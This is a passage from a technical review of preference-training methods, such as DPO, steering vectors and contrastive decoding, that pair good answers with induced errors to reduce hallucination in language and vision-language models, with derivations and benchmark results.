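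Duong and colleagues found that α worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. At higher values, the rejected texts had so little to do with the source that the model could easily distinguish them from the reference texts and learned almost nothing. At low values, the two responses were so similar that training made both less likely, and the model began to repeat itself. The image experiments left open whether the gains come from the induced errors or just from preferring reference texts to the model's own. The result at low α suggests that the words written without the source matter, because the rejected response is close to the model's ordinary text when α is near 0, and training against it did harm.

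SCOPE's measured gains were consistent for summaries. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, Llama 2 7B's score for how well the article supported the summary rose from 56.3 to 65.1 out of 100. On summaries of medical studies, it rose from 46.9 to 58.2. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts the preferences of a model not given the source as each answer is generated, scored 57.6 on XSum and 52.7 on the medical summaries. Five people also compared 125 pairs of table descriptions for faithfulness. They preferred SCOPE's description in 40.0% of cases, preferred an ordinarily fine-tuned model's in 15.2%, and judged the rest equal.

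However, the summaries became less like the ones people write. On XSum, their score for overlap with the reference summaries fell from 34.9 to 27.6. Duong and colleagues suggest that the model may have been departing from the patterns of ordinary fine-tuning and avoiding irrelevant text, but they also noticed that it tended to quote the article directly. A quotation is almost always faithful to its source, so the model may have become more faithful partly by copying more. The gains were also smaller for a general-purpose assistant than for models specialised in one task. The assistant's XSum support score rose only from 84.7 to 86.6.

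### Steering the activations

Amplifying certain layers of a model might also bring out its default without changing its input. ParamMute reports that a larger share of the neurons in some middle and later layers was active when the model's belief conflicted with the document. Huang and colleagues reduced the output of those layers, and answers that conflicted with the document became less likely. They did not try amplifying the layers.

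A steering vector is a more general tool for such changes. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, describe the usual way to compute one. The experimenter prompts a model to write some responses that show a trait and others that avoid it, and a second model discards those that miss their target. The experimenter then averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

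$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = h_t + s\,v$$

In the second equation, the program adds the vector *v*, multiplied by a strength *s*, to the activations *h_t* at each token *t*. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but suppose a layer had only two, which averaged (3, 1) in flattering responses and (1, 1) in frank ones. The vector would be (2, 0), and adding it would raise the first number and leave the second unchanged. Researchers have computed vectors for sycophancy, hallucination and refusal, among other traits.

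To make a preference pair, a developer could sample the rejected response with the vector added and the chosen response without it, then train with the vector switched off. Both responses would answer the same prompt, so the rejected one could neither pick up wording from a negative instruction nor comment on a missing document.

There is little direct evidence for this procedure. Most work that combines steering with preference data instead uses preference pairs to learn better steering vectors, as in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) and *YaPO* (2026). *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) comes closer by applying steering to rejected responses during preference training. Some of the rejected responses in its data refused harmful requests, so training on them could teach the model to refuse less. The experimenters added a refusal vector while the model processed those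 responses. Because the vector then accounts for the refusal, training should do less to weaken refusal in the model's weights. This worked better than steering on the chosen responses. However, the experimenters did not use steering to obtain the rejected responses.

Research on steering in general suggests that the labels would often be wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews earlier findings that a vector can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular inputs. If a sycophancy vector made three answers in ten more frank, those three pairs would be labelled backwards.

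Braun tested steering on 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B and found it more reliable when the differences between the positive and negative examples all pointed in similar directions. When they pointed in many directions, a single vector summarized the behavior poorly. Developers could check for this before steering.

Subbiah and colleagues tested steering on two models with 36 writing styles. It worked best for traits that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone or bullet points, and worst for less conventional ones that matter only in certain places, such as rhyme. Many steering vectors had less effect on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to compute them, and strong steering could make the text incoherent. The study did not cover factual errors, but a wrong date in an otherwise accurate summary is also confined to one place. If the pattern holds for such errors, steering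 would be better at producing a flattering tone than a realistic false detail.

### Taking errors from a weaker model

A developer can also get negative examples by giving the question to a weaker model, without changing the input or the activations. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training with such examples can improve a model even when the chosen responses are no better than those the model already writes.

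They first demonstrated the effect by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. When they instead used DPO, with three-heading answers as the chosen responses and two-heading answers as the rejected ones, the average rose to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. The model had learned to prefer more headings, but the pairs set no limit on the number, and the same could happen with any other shortcut.

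The main experiment trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and rejected responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on the original Tülu 3 data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of grading by GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0. The assumption that the larger Qwen model's response is better matched GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time.

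Training on pairs of responses that differed in quality did not always help. Tülu got worse when Geng and colleagues paired responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses in a pair were better than what Tülu could write, and both became less likely during training, so Tülu may have been unlearning good answers.

The developers of Olmo 3 used a much wider gap, between models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The benefit may depend on the model being trained. When Curci and colleagues used a Qwen3 pair of those sizes to train a 1-billion-parameter model, its average scores changed by less than one point. Training with such pairs can also pass on unwanted habits, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports for sycophancy.

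The rejected responses in these datasets contain another model's defaults. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may get a sum wrong because it cannot do the arithmetic. Tülu might never make that mistake, in which case training it to make the wrong sum less likely doesn't correct a habit it has. The results fit this reading, because the gains were broad and not tied to a particular fault. Tülu's score rose from 31.2 to 42.6 on competition mathematics and from 12.2 to 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to general requests. Its score on PopQA, which tests recall of facts, rose only from 29.6 to 31.7.

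The theory behind delta learning makes the same point more exactly. Geng and colleagues studied logistic regression, in which a model is just a direction in space and is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. Let *a₀*, *a_c* and *a_r* be the cosines of the angles between the true direction and the student, the teacher that supplies chosen answers and the teacher that supplies rejected ones. Let *e₀*, *e_c* and *e_r* be their errors, meaning the part of each direction, scaled to length 1, that is perpendicular to the truth. With enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student is very likely to improve if

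$$\kappa = (a_c - a_r)(1 - a_0^2) - a_0 \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one. The second measures how much the teachers' errors overlap with the student's. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so this term is usually close to zero. The proof that weak teachers can help therefore relies on their errors being mostly unrelated to the student's.

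Suppose the student's cosine is 0.8, the chosen teacher's is 0.6, and the rejected teacher's is 0.4. If their errors are unrelated, κ is 0.072, so the student improves. If the rejected teacher's errors have a cosine of 0.5 with the student's errors, κ rises to 0.29. If the chosen teacher's errors do instead, κ falls to −0.12, and the first steps of training make the student worse.

In this simple model, the student learns more from rejected answers that contain its own mistakes, provided the chosen answers do not contain them too. This is a reason to induce errors in the model being trained instead of taking them from a weaker one, though a language model is far more complicated than a linear classifier.

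## What does a model learn from a good answer paired with an induced error?

With unlimited data and perfect training, a model would learn how much more common each answer is among the chosen than the rejected responses. It would favour answers that the inducing condition makes rarer and avoid those it makes more common, whether or not they are true. Real training falls well short of this result and can also make good answers less likely.

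### The reward that best fits the labels

Suppose the chosen responses to one input come from a distribution *p₊* and the rejected responses come independently from another, *p₋*. For a photograph, *p₊* might describe the model's answers to the sharp picture and *p₋* its answers when most of the picture is masked.

Take two possible answers, *a* and *b*. Pairs with *a* chosen and *b* rejected turn up in proportion to *p₊*(*a*)*p₋*(*b*), and pairs with the opposite labels in proportion to *p₊*(*b*)*p₋*(*a*). Among all pairs of these two answers, the share in which *a* is the chosen one is therefore

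$$P(a \text{ chosen}) = \frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(a)\,p_-(b) + p_+(b)\,p_-(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)} - \log\frac{p_+(b)}{p_-(b)}\right)$$

DPO assumes that every answer has a reward *r*, and that the probability of preferring *a* to *b* is σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)). The two expressions match if

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The constant can take any value, because only differences in reward affect the loss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* uses the same result to predict how sycophancy passes from the models that write the data to the model being trained.

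The next step is to find the model that this reward leads to. DPO looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution, into which the reward above can be substituted:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

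*Z*(*x*) rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Before this rescaling, an answer twice as common among the chosen responses has its probability multiplied by 2 if β is 1, and by 1,024 if β is 0.1.

If the chosen responses are the model's own answers to the clean input, the reference model is the same as *p₊*, and the formula becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_+(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}\; p_-(y \mid x)^{-1/\beta}$$

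Contrastive decoding, which subtracts the preferences of a worse run of the model as it writes an answer, has the same form. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *HICD*, write the probability of the next token as

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \exp\left[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\mathrm{original}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \alpha \log p_{\mathrm{induced}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

When α equals 1/β, DPO's ideal result differs from contrastive decoding only in that it reweights whole answers instead of one token at a time. With whole-answer reweighting, the probability of a first token depends on all the answers it could lead to.

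### A worked example

Suppose a model completes the sentence "Next to the table there is" with "a chair", "nothing" or "a dog". Its answers to the clean picture are the chosen responses, its answers to the masked picture are the rejected ones, and β is 1. The masked run is the same for both photographs below, because the mask hides whatever is beside the table.

| Photograph | Answer | Clean run | Masked run | Ratio | Clean run × ratio | After ideal training |
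|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chair | a chair | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.1125 | 0.03 |
| No chair | nothing | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 3.6 | 0.94 |
| No chair | a dog | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Chair present | a chair | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.6125 | 0.55 |
| Chair present | nothing | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Chair present | a dog | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the photograph without a chair, training works as intended, and the probability of the correct answer, "nothing", rises from 0.60 to 0.94. The false dog, however, gets a reward of log 1, which is zero, because masking the picture does not make that answer more common. Its probability falls only because "nothing" takes up so much of the total. The dog accounts for a quarter of the model's errors on this picture before training and nearly half afterwards. Training does not directly correct errors that the inducing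 condition does not amplify.

Training makes the model worse on the photograph that contains a chair. The probability of the true answer falls from 0.70 to 0.55, because the model was more likely to mention a chair without the picture than with it. Training penalises the habit of mentioning a chair even when the photograph contains one. The probability would have risen only if the picture had made the model more confident in the true answer.

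Both results depend on using the model's own answers as the chosen responses. A developer could instead use reference answers that are correct 98% of the time, with the other 2% split evenly between the two wrong answers. The probability of the correct answer, "chair", would then rise from 0.70 to about 0.97, and "dog" would get a negative reward in both photographs. But "dog" would get the same penalty if the rejected responses came from the clean picture, so masking the picture doesn't add to the penalty.

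The example uses a large β to keep the numbers readable. At 0.1, a common setting, using the model's own answers as chosen responses would push the probability of the true chair below 0.001. Training in practice ends long before that point, so the example shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

### Where the ideal result breaks down

The derivation assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent. When GPT-4V writes an error into a correct answer, or a masked model continues a correct sentence, the rejected response depends on the chosen one. The data then pair each good answer only with altered versions of itself, and the good answer is always preferred. No finite reward fits such labels best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards widens. The labels also give no information about how either response compares with other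 answers.

Long answers cause a similar problem, since a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice and most possible answers never appear in the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that a training step gives no signal towards a good answer that is missing from the pairs. In a real network, though, changing the probability of one answer also changes the probability of others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a test on 64 prompts in which one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one, and barely affected unrelated answers. What a model learns about unseen answers therefore depends on which answers it represents as similar, which the derivation does not cover.

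The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a counterexample with one prompt, three possible answers and a model with one parameter. DPO can make the best answer less likely, make a worse one more likely, and lower the average reward, depending on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

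### Subtracting induced errors at answer time

Contrastive decoding avoids these training problems because it calculates the formula directly for each token and leaves the model's weights unchanged. However, it requires running both the ordinary model and the worse version for every answer. Three methods for text models induce hallucinations solely for use in contrastive decoding.

Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on false answers, then subtracts the copy's predictions from the original model's during decoding. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *DHI* that such a copy reproduces only the kinds of error in its training data. Their method, Diverse Hallucination Induction, starts from correct answers and marks the words that state the fact. It trains the copy on the rest of each sentence while discouraging it from producing the marked words, so that the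 copy can make whatever mistake it is most prone to. During training, it also stops later words from attending to the marked ones, to keep the rest of the sentence coherent.

HICD needs no fine-tuning. It alters attention heads, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Jiang and colleagues estimate how much each head matters to right and wrong answers on a given task. They then flatten the attention of selected heads so they draw equally on every earlier token, relevant or not.

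Unlike the formula in *HICD*, DHI subtracts the copy's scores without giving extra weight to the ordinary model's scores. At full strength, this ranks tokens only by the ratio of the two probabilities. A word with a probability of 0.001 in the ordinary run and 0.00001 in the induced run would have a ratio of 100, so it would rank above "nothing", which has a ratio of 6 in the first photograph. DHI therefore considers only tokens that the ordinary model scores highly.

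Guo and colleagues tested ICD and DHI with Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. The share of probability assigned to true answers rose from 54.6% to 69.7% with ICD and 72.6% with DHI. The share of questions on which the best true answer outranked every false one rose much less, from 37.6% to 40.5% with ICD and 41.9% with DHI. Most of the improvement therefore came from shifting probability between answers without changing which answer ranked first.

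The strength of the induction matters too. When Guo and colleagues raised DHI's strength setting from 0.05 to 0.20, its average score fell from 53.2 to 50.4. They attribute the drop to the induced errors becoming implausible or incoherent. That explanation is doubtful, because a higher setting in their published loss trains the copy more strongly towards the correct words.

Gains on one task can also come with losses on another. HICD raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, from 78.3% to 84.3%. But it lowered the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model ranked the best true answer first, from 28.5% to 24.0%. For vision-language models, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) concludes that contrastive decoding does not reduce object hallucination.

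### How much each pair teaches

In training, the model moves towards the ideal result in small steps. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w\,(g_c - g_r), \qquad w = \sigma\left(\beta \log R_r - \beta \log R_c\right)$$

Here *g_c* and *g_r* are the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, meaning the directions in which the model's parameters would move to make each response more likely. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the weight *w* scales both changes. The weight depends only on how far the two probabilities have moved since training began. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, point out that every pair starts with a weight of one half. A rejected response about pixels therefore starts with the same weight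 as one about four chairs.

The model learns little from implausible responses for a different reason. The loss depends on proportional changes in probability, so reducing the probability of "pixel" from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers the loss as much as reducing that of "chair" from 0.30 to 0.0003. But the reduction for "pixel" frees almost no probability for better answers. If β is 0.1, it also cuts the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.33, which weakens the update towards the chosen response.

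Cai and colleagues measured the effect with models that write programs. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes to imitate GPT-4o's solutions, then applied DPO with more GPT-4o solutions as the chosen responses. Within each size, only the rejected responses varied. The table shows the percentage of attempts at new problems that passed every test. "Chosen only" means further imitation without rejected responses, and "own errors" come from the model just before DPO.

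| Model in training | Chosen only | Gibberish | Smaller model's errors, wrong problem | Smaller model's errors, right problem | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 65.5 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

Gibberish added about one point for the smallest model and almost nothing for the others, even though training suppressed it more strongly than any real program. Failed programs from a smaller model helped at every model size. About half or more of their advantage over gibberish remained when Cai and colleagues attached them to the wrong problems. Even programs with shuffled tokens beat gibberish by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from general features of poor code rather than from correcting a particular mistake on a particular problem.

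The last column complicates the case for on-policy data. Training against the model's own errors was worse than using no rejected responses at three of the four sizes, and made almost no difference at the fourth. Cai and colleagues suggest that these errors are often almost correct. For example, if the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest gets the main step wrong, but one that finds the largest and never returns anything below zero fails only when every number is negative. Training against the second program also makes its correct part less likely.

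To test this explanation, they drew eight wrong programs per problem from each of five models and compared using the ones the reference model found more likely with using the ones it found less likely. The less likely programs gave better results for all five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. This may not hold for describing pictures, but a caption whose only error is an invented chair is also a near miss.

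### Where the lost probability goes

Training against near misses can also make the chosen responses less likely on average, even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Displacement is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell on test data. In Cai and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model, the log-probability of the chosen programs fell by an average of 6.7 to 10.9, depending on the source of the rejected ones. These are totals for whole programs, so the change per token was small. Still, in only 5% to 13% of pairs, the rejected program lost probability and the chosen one did not.

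Some displacement occurs even when DPO reaches its ideal result. According to *From r to Q* (2024), if developers first train the reference model to match the chosen responses, the average log-probability of those responses must fall during DPO. It falls by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the final model has moved from the reference. In the example of the photograph without a chair, the average falls by 0.56, although the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.60 to 0.94. This happens because three in ten of the chosen responses said "a chair", and those became much less likely. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that displacement can also be part of learning complex preferences, as the model spreads probability from a few favoured answers over many acceptable ones.

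The catastrophic kind, in which probability moves to an answer with the opposite meaning, can occur even in very simple training. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

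A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents each word by one number for how affirmative it is: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", a training step shifts the model's internal state in proportion to the difference between their numbers, which is +1. Each word's score then changes by its own number times that shift, so "Yes" gains 1, "No" loses 1 and "Never" loses 2. The step raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

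For longer answers, Razin and colleagues predict displacement from a similarity score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle s_c, s_r \rangle - \lVert s_c \rVert^2$$

Here *s_c* and *s_r* are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means the two responses are more similar, and the probability of the chosen one tends to fall more during training. In one experiment, training Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the drop.

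Keeping the rejected response close to the chosen one leaves the model fewer shortcuts to learn but makes displacement more likely. Duong and colleagues ran into this problem when their rejected summaries were too close to the reference texts.

Changing the loss is another way to limit displacement. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking DPO* that the DPO loss can approach its minimum as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. They replace the policy's probability for the rejected response with the average of the policy's and the reference model's. Reducing the rejected response's probability from its reference level to zero then lowers the loss only as much as halving it would in ordinary DPO, so any further reduction in the loss has to come from making the chosen response more likely. On a test of following instructions, this change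 raised the score from 25.3 to 27.2 for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 72.7 to 74.3 for a 7-billion-parameter one. They ran each configuration only once, so the gains are uncertain, especially the smaller one.

### The squeezing effect

Lowering an unlikely response can also strengthen whatever the model already favours. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect, building on earlier work with Danica Sutherland. It follows from the way a model turns scores, called logits, into probabilities. If a training step of size η pushes down token *r*, the logits change by

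$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1-p_r), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta\, p_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

Training against a token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most. Suppose a photograph shows no chair, but the model gives "chair" a probability of 0.60, "nothing" 0.30, "dog" 0.099 and "pixel" 0.001. One step of size 1 against "pixel" raises "chair" to 0.68 and lowers "nothing" to 0.25. Training against a word the model would almost never have used has made the default error, "chair", more likely.

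DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, which can cancel the squeeze. If the chosen and rejected words follow the same text, the changes to all other logits cancel. Once the two responses diverge, each word in the rejected response follows text that the chosen one does not contain, so nothing cancels the squeeze there.

It is unclear how much this matters over a full training run. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a case in which the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but a third, non-preferred answer that was already likely before DPO also became more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, warn against assuming that a result about single training steps holds for a whole run. They collected answers from a model at the end of DPO training,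 then measured what had pushed the model towards those answers at earlier stages.

On new prompts from the same dataset, training towards the chosen responses accounted for most of the effect, and training away from the rejected ones had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, training away from the rejected responses at first moved the model away from the final answers and later moved it towards them. Rejected responses may therefore matter most for inputs unlike the training data, where a developer is less likely to notice a bad effect.

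In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) try to prevent squeezing in vision-language models. DPO already gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, but they argue that it still pushes too hard against responses that are already unlikely. They add a second weight to the rejected half, which approaches zero as the model's average log-probability per token for that response falls. A rejected response about pixels would then have little effect, while one about four chairs would keep most of its influence.

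With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, plain DPO left accuracy on MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, at the original 84.9%, while the modified version raised it to 89.6%. The modified version used a different first stage of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new weight. The main benchmarks covered captioning and general visual questions, so they do not show whether the model hallucinated less.

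## Do induced errors match the errors a model makes unprompted?

Induced errors often match unprompted ones only partly, and how closely depends on how the developer induces them. The match is closest when the developer lets the model make its own mistakes and checks its answers with an object detector. Even then, training on these errors may not prevent related ones. For example, a model that has learned not to invent chairs in its descriptions may still name the colour of a nonexistent chair when asked.

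### How to measure a match

The most direct measure is how likely the model is to give the rejected response to the clean input. A developer can compute this from the reference model's probabilities, usually as an average log-probability per token, but the average can hide a very unlikely token. Suppose a response has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 0.9 and the erroneous one, "pixels", has a probability of 0.0001. The average is the same as if every token had a probability of 0.57, so the response looks plausible, although the model would almost never write "pixels" there. A cruder method that avoids this problem is to ask the model the same question several times, say ten, and count how many answers contain the error.

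Developers can also compare the kinds of error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) lists three influences on natural hallucinations: which objects usually occur together, what the preceding text makes likely, and how far into the answer the model is. To imitate them, the model writes a sentence, without seeing the picture, about an absent object that often accompanies the ones present, and the program inserts this sentence into an ordinary answer. The position matters because models mention more invented objects and fewer real ones towards the end of a description, as Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*.

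The most demanding test is whether training against the induced errors also reduces errors that the developer never induced, as it should if the induced errors have the same cause as the model's ordinary ones. For example, a model trained only on descriptions should get better at answering questions such as "Is there a chair?"

### The argument against errors written by others

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that most preference data for hallucination comes from the wrong source. Training against the errors that GPT-4V wrote for POVID makes the correct answers more likely, but the model may never have been likely to make those errors, so its own hallucinations remain. POVID's noisy images do induce errors from the model itself, but these are often broken phrases.

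In other methods, an expert corrects the model's answers. The rejected responses then contain real errors, but the model may be so unlikely to write the corrected versions that DPO can't teach it to. If a developer instead samples both responses from the model and has a judge choose between them, both may contain the same hallucination, so the pair doesn't train the model to avoid it.

Their own method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment followed by DPO), has four steps:

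1. The model answers questions about a set of pictures.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the picture and a reference answer, rates how serious the hallucinations in each sentence are, and corrects the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. The model trains by imitation on the corrected answers and the reference answers, so that it becomes likely to write them.
4. DPO starts from this new model. The corrected and reference answers are the chosen responses, and the model's original answers are the rejected ones. Extra terms in the loss encourage the model to use the picture and keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

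Yang, Luo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5-7B on 4,800 examples. They tested it on AMBER, which has 1,004 pictures, each with a list of the objects in it, and on Object HalBench, which checks 300 descriptions for invented objects.

| Training | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER: real objects mentioned | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
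| Imitation only (steps 1–3) | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO without imitation | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| All four steps | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

Adding the imitation step roughly halved hallucination rates compared with DPO alone. But DPO alone also helped substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can never learn from very unlikely chosen responses. Yang, Luo and colleagues also measured the probability of 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO alone barely changed it, while the full method raised it considerably. DPO alone therefore seems to have worked mainly by making the model's own errors less likely. This supports using real errors as rejected responses, even though the argument about probability concerns the chosen ones.

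It is less certain that training on written errors leaves a model's hallucinations in place. When Yang, Luo and colleagues tested the released POVID model, it invented objects in 50.7% of its Object HalBench descriptions, only five points below the original model. Peng and colleagues report a fall from 52.7% to 33.4% for the same method. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) reports a similar fall, from 51.3% to 31.6%. The studies may have used different prompts or settings, but in two of the three, POVID reduced the rate by more than a third.

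### Using the model's own errors

Peng and colleagues' method, SENTINEL, needs no inducing condition. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description, and two detectors look for every object the candidates mention. A sentence counts as hallucinated if it names an object that neither detector finds, and as correct if both detectors find all its objects. SENTINEL makes a preference pair from one sentence of each kind, adds the correct sentence to the description, and repeats this for the next sentence.

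Training on 8,600 of these pairs cut the share of LLaVA 1.5-7B's Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 52.7% to 4.3%. On AMBER, the hallucination rate fell from 35.5% to 14.6%. Always continuing from a correct sentence mattered. The Object HalBench figure was 8.6% when the program instead continued from whatever sentence the model would ordinarily have written, and 14.3% when it continued from a hallucinated sentence. Apparently the text before an error need not be what the model would ordinarily write, though the error itself should be.

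Peng and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences in every pair, which made the wording less like the model's own. The rewriting did little harm, raising the hallucination rate on Object HalBench only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

Nam and Jeong found a much larger penalty when another model wrote the responses from scratch. Their method, ViPSy, gives the model a list of objects that a larger model has confirmed are in the picture. The model writes eight descriptions, and the larger model picks the best and worst as the preference pair. Across five measures of hallucination, LLaVA 1.5-7B's average fell from 25.24 to 3.72. When three other models wrote the descriptions instead, the averages were between 11.22 and 16.00.

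The two results are compatible if the content of an error matters more than its wording. GPT-4's rewriting presumably kept most of the objects LLaVA had hallucinated, whereas another model hallucinates different ones. However, the other models in the ViPSy experiment wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the rejected ones may account for only part of the difference.

### Adversarial images

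Sampling finds only the errors that a model happens to make. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, look for likely errors more actively. Instead of random noise, they add noise designed to make the right answer less likely. The program starts with the clean picture *I* and changes it 20 times:

$$I^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(I^{(t)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_I \log p_\theta(y_c \mid q, I^{(t)})\right)$$

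The gradient measures how a small change to each pixel value would affect the probability of the chosen response *y_c* to the question *q*. Each step moves every value by α = 4/255 in the direction that lowers this probability. The function Π keeps the values within a fixed distance of the originals, so the noise stays faint. The model then answers the question with the altered picture, and that answer becomes the rejected response for the original picture.

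In one example, Qwen2-VL-7B was asked which historical landmarks were visible in an image. It named the Colosseum and the Pantheon with adversarial noise, but said only that there was a castle with random noise. The Colosseum is a good example of a default because it is a famous answer to almost any question about old landmarks.

To choose their training examples, Liu and colleagues defined image information gain:

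$$\mathrm{IIG}(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid q, I) - \log p_\theta(y \mid q, I_{\text{blank}})$$

The score measures how much more likely a response becomes when the model sees the picture instead of a blank one. The chosen responses were 10,000 reference answers with high scores. The rejected responses' scores stayed low throughout training, which suggests that those answers depended little on the picture. Low scores do not show that the model was likely to give those answers, because an answer scores zero whenever its probability is the same with the picture and the blank, whether that probability is 0.2 or 0.0001.

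The training results favour adversarial noise. Liu and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning instead of DPO, with a reward of 2 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B originally invented objects in 14.1% of its descriptions. Training with errors from random noise lowered this to 12.4%, and training with errors from adversarial noise lowered it to 7.5%. On MMHALBench, which tests open-ended answers, the two kinds of noise gave almost identical scores of 3.57 and 3.56, both below the original model's 3.68.

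The full method adds about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, for which a program can check the model's answers during training. It reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object to 6.4%. Much of the benefit did not require induced errors, since training on the checked questions alone reduced that share to 9.1% and gave the best MMHALBench score, 3.83.

### Removing an object the scene suggests

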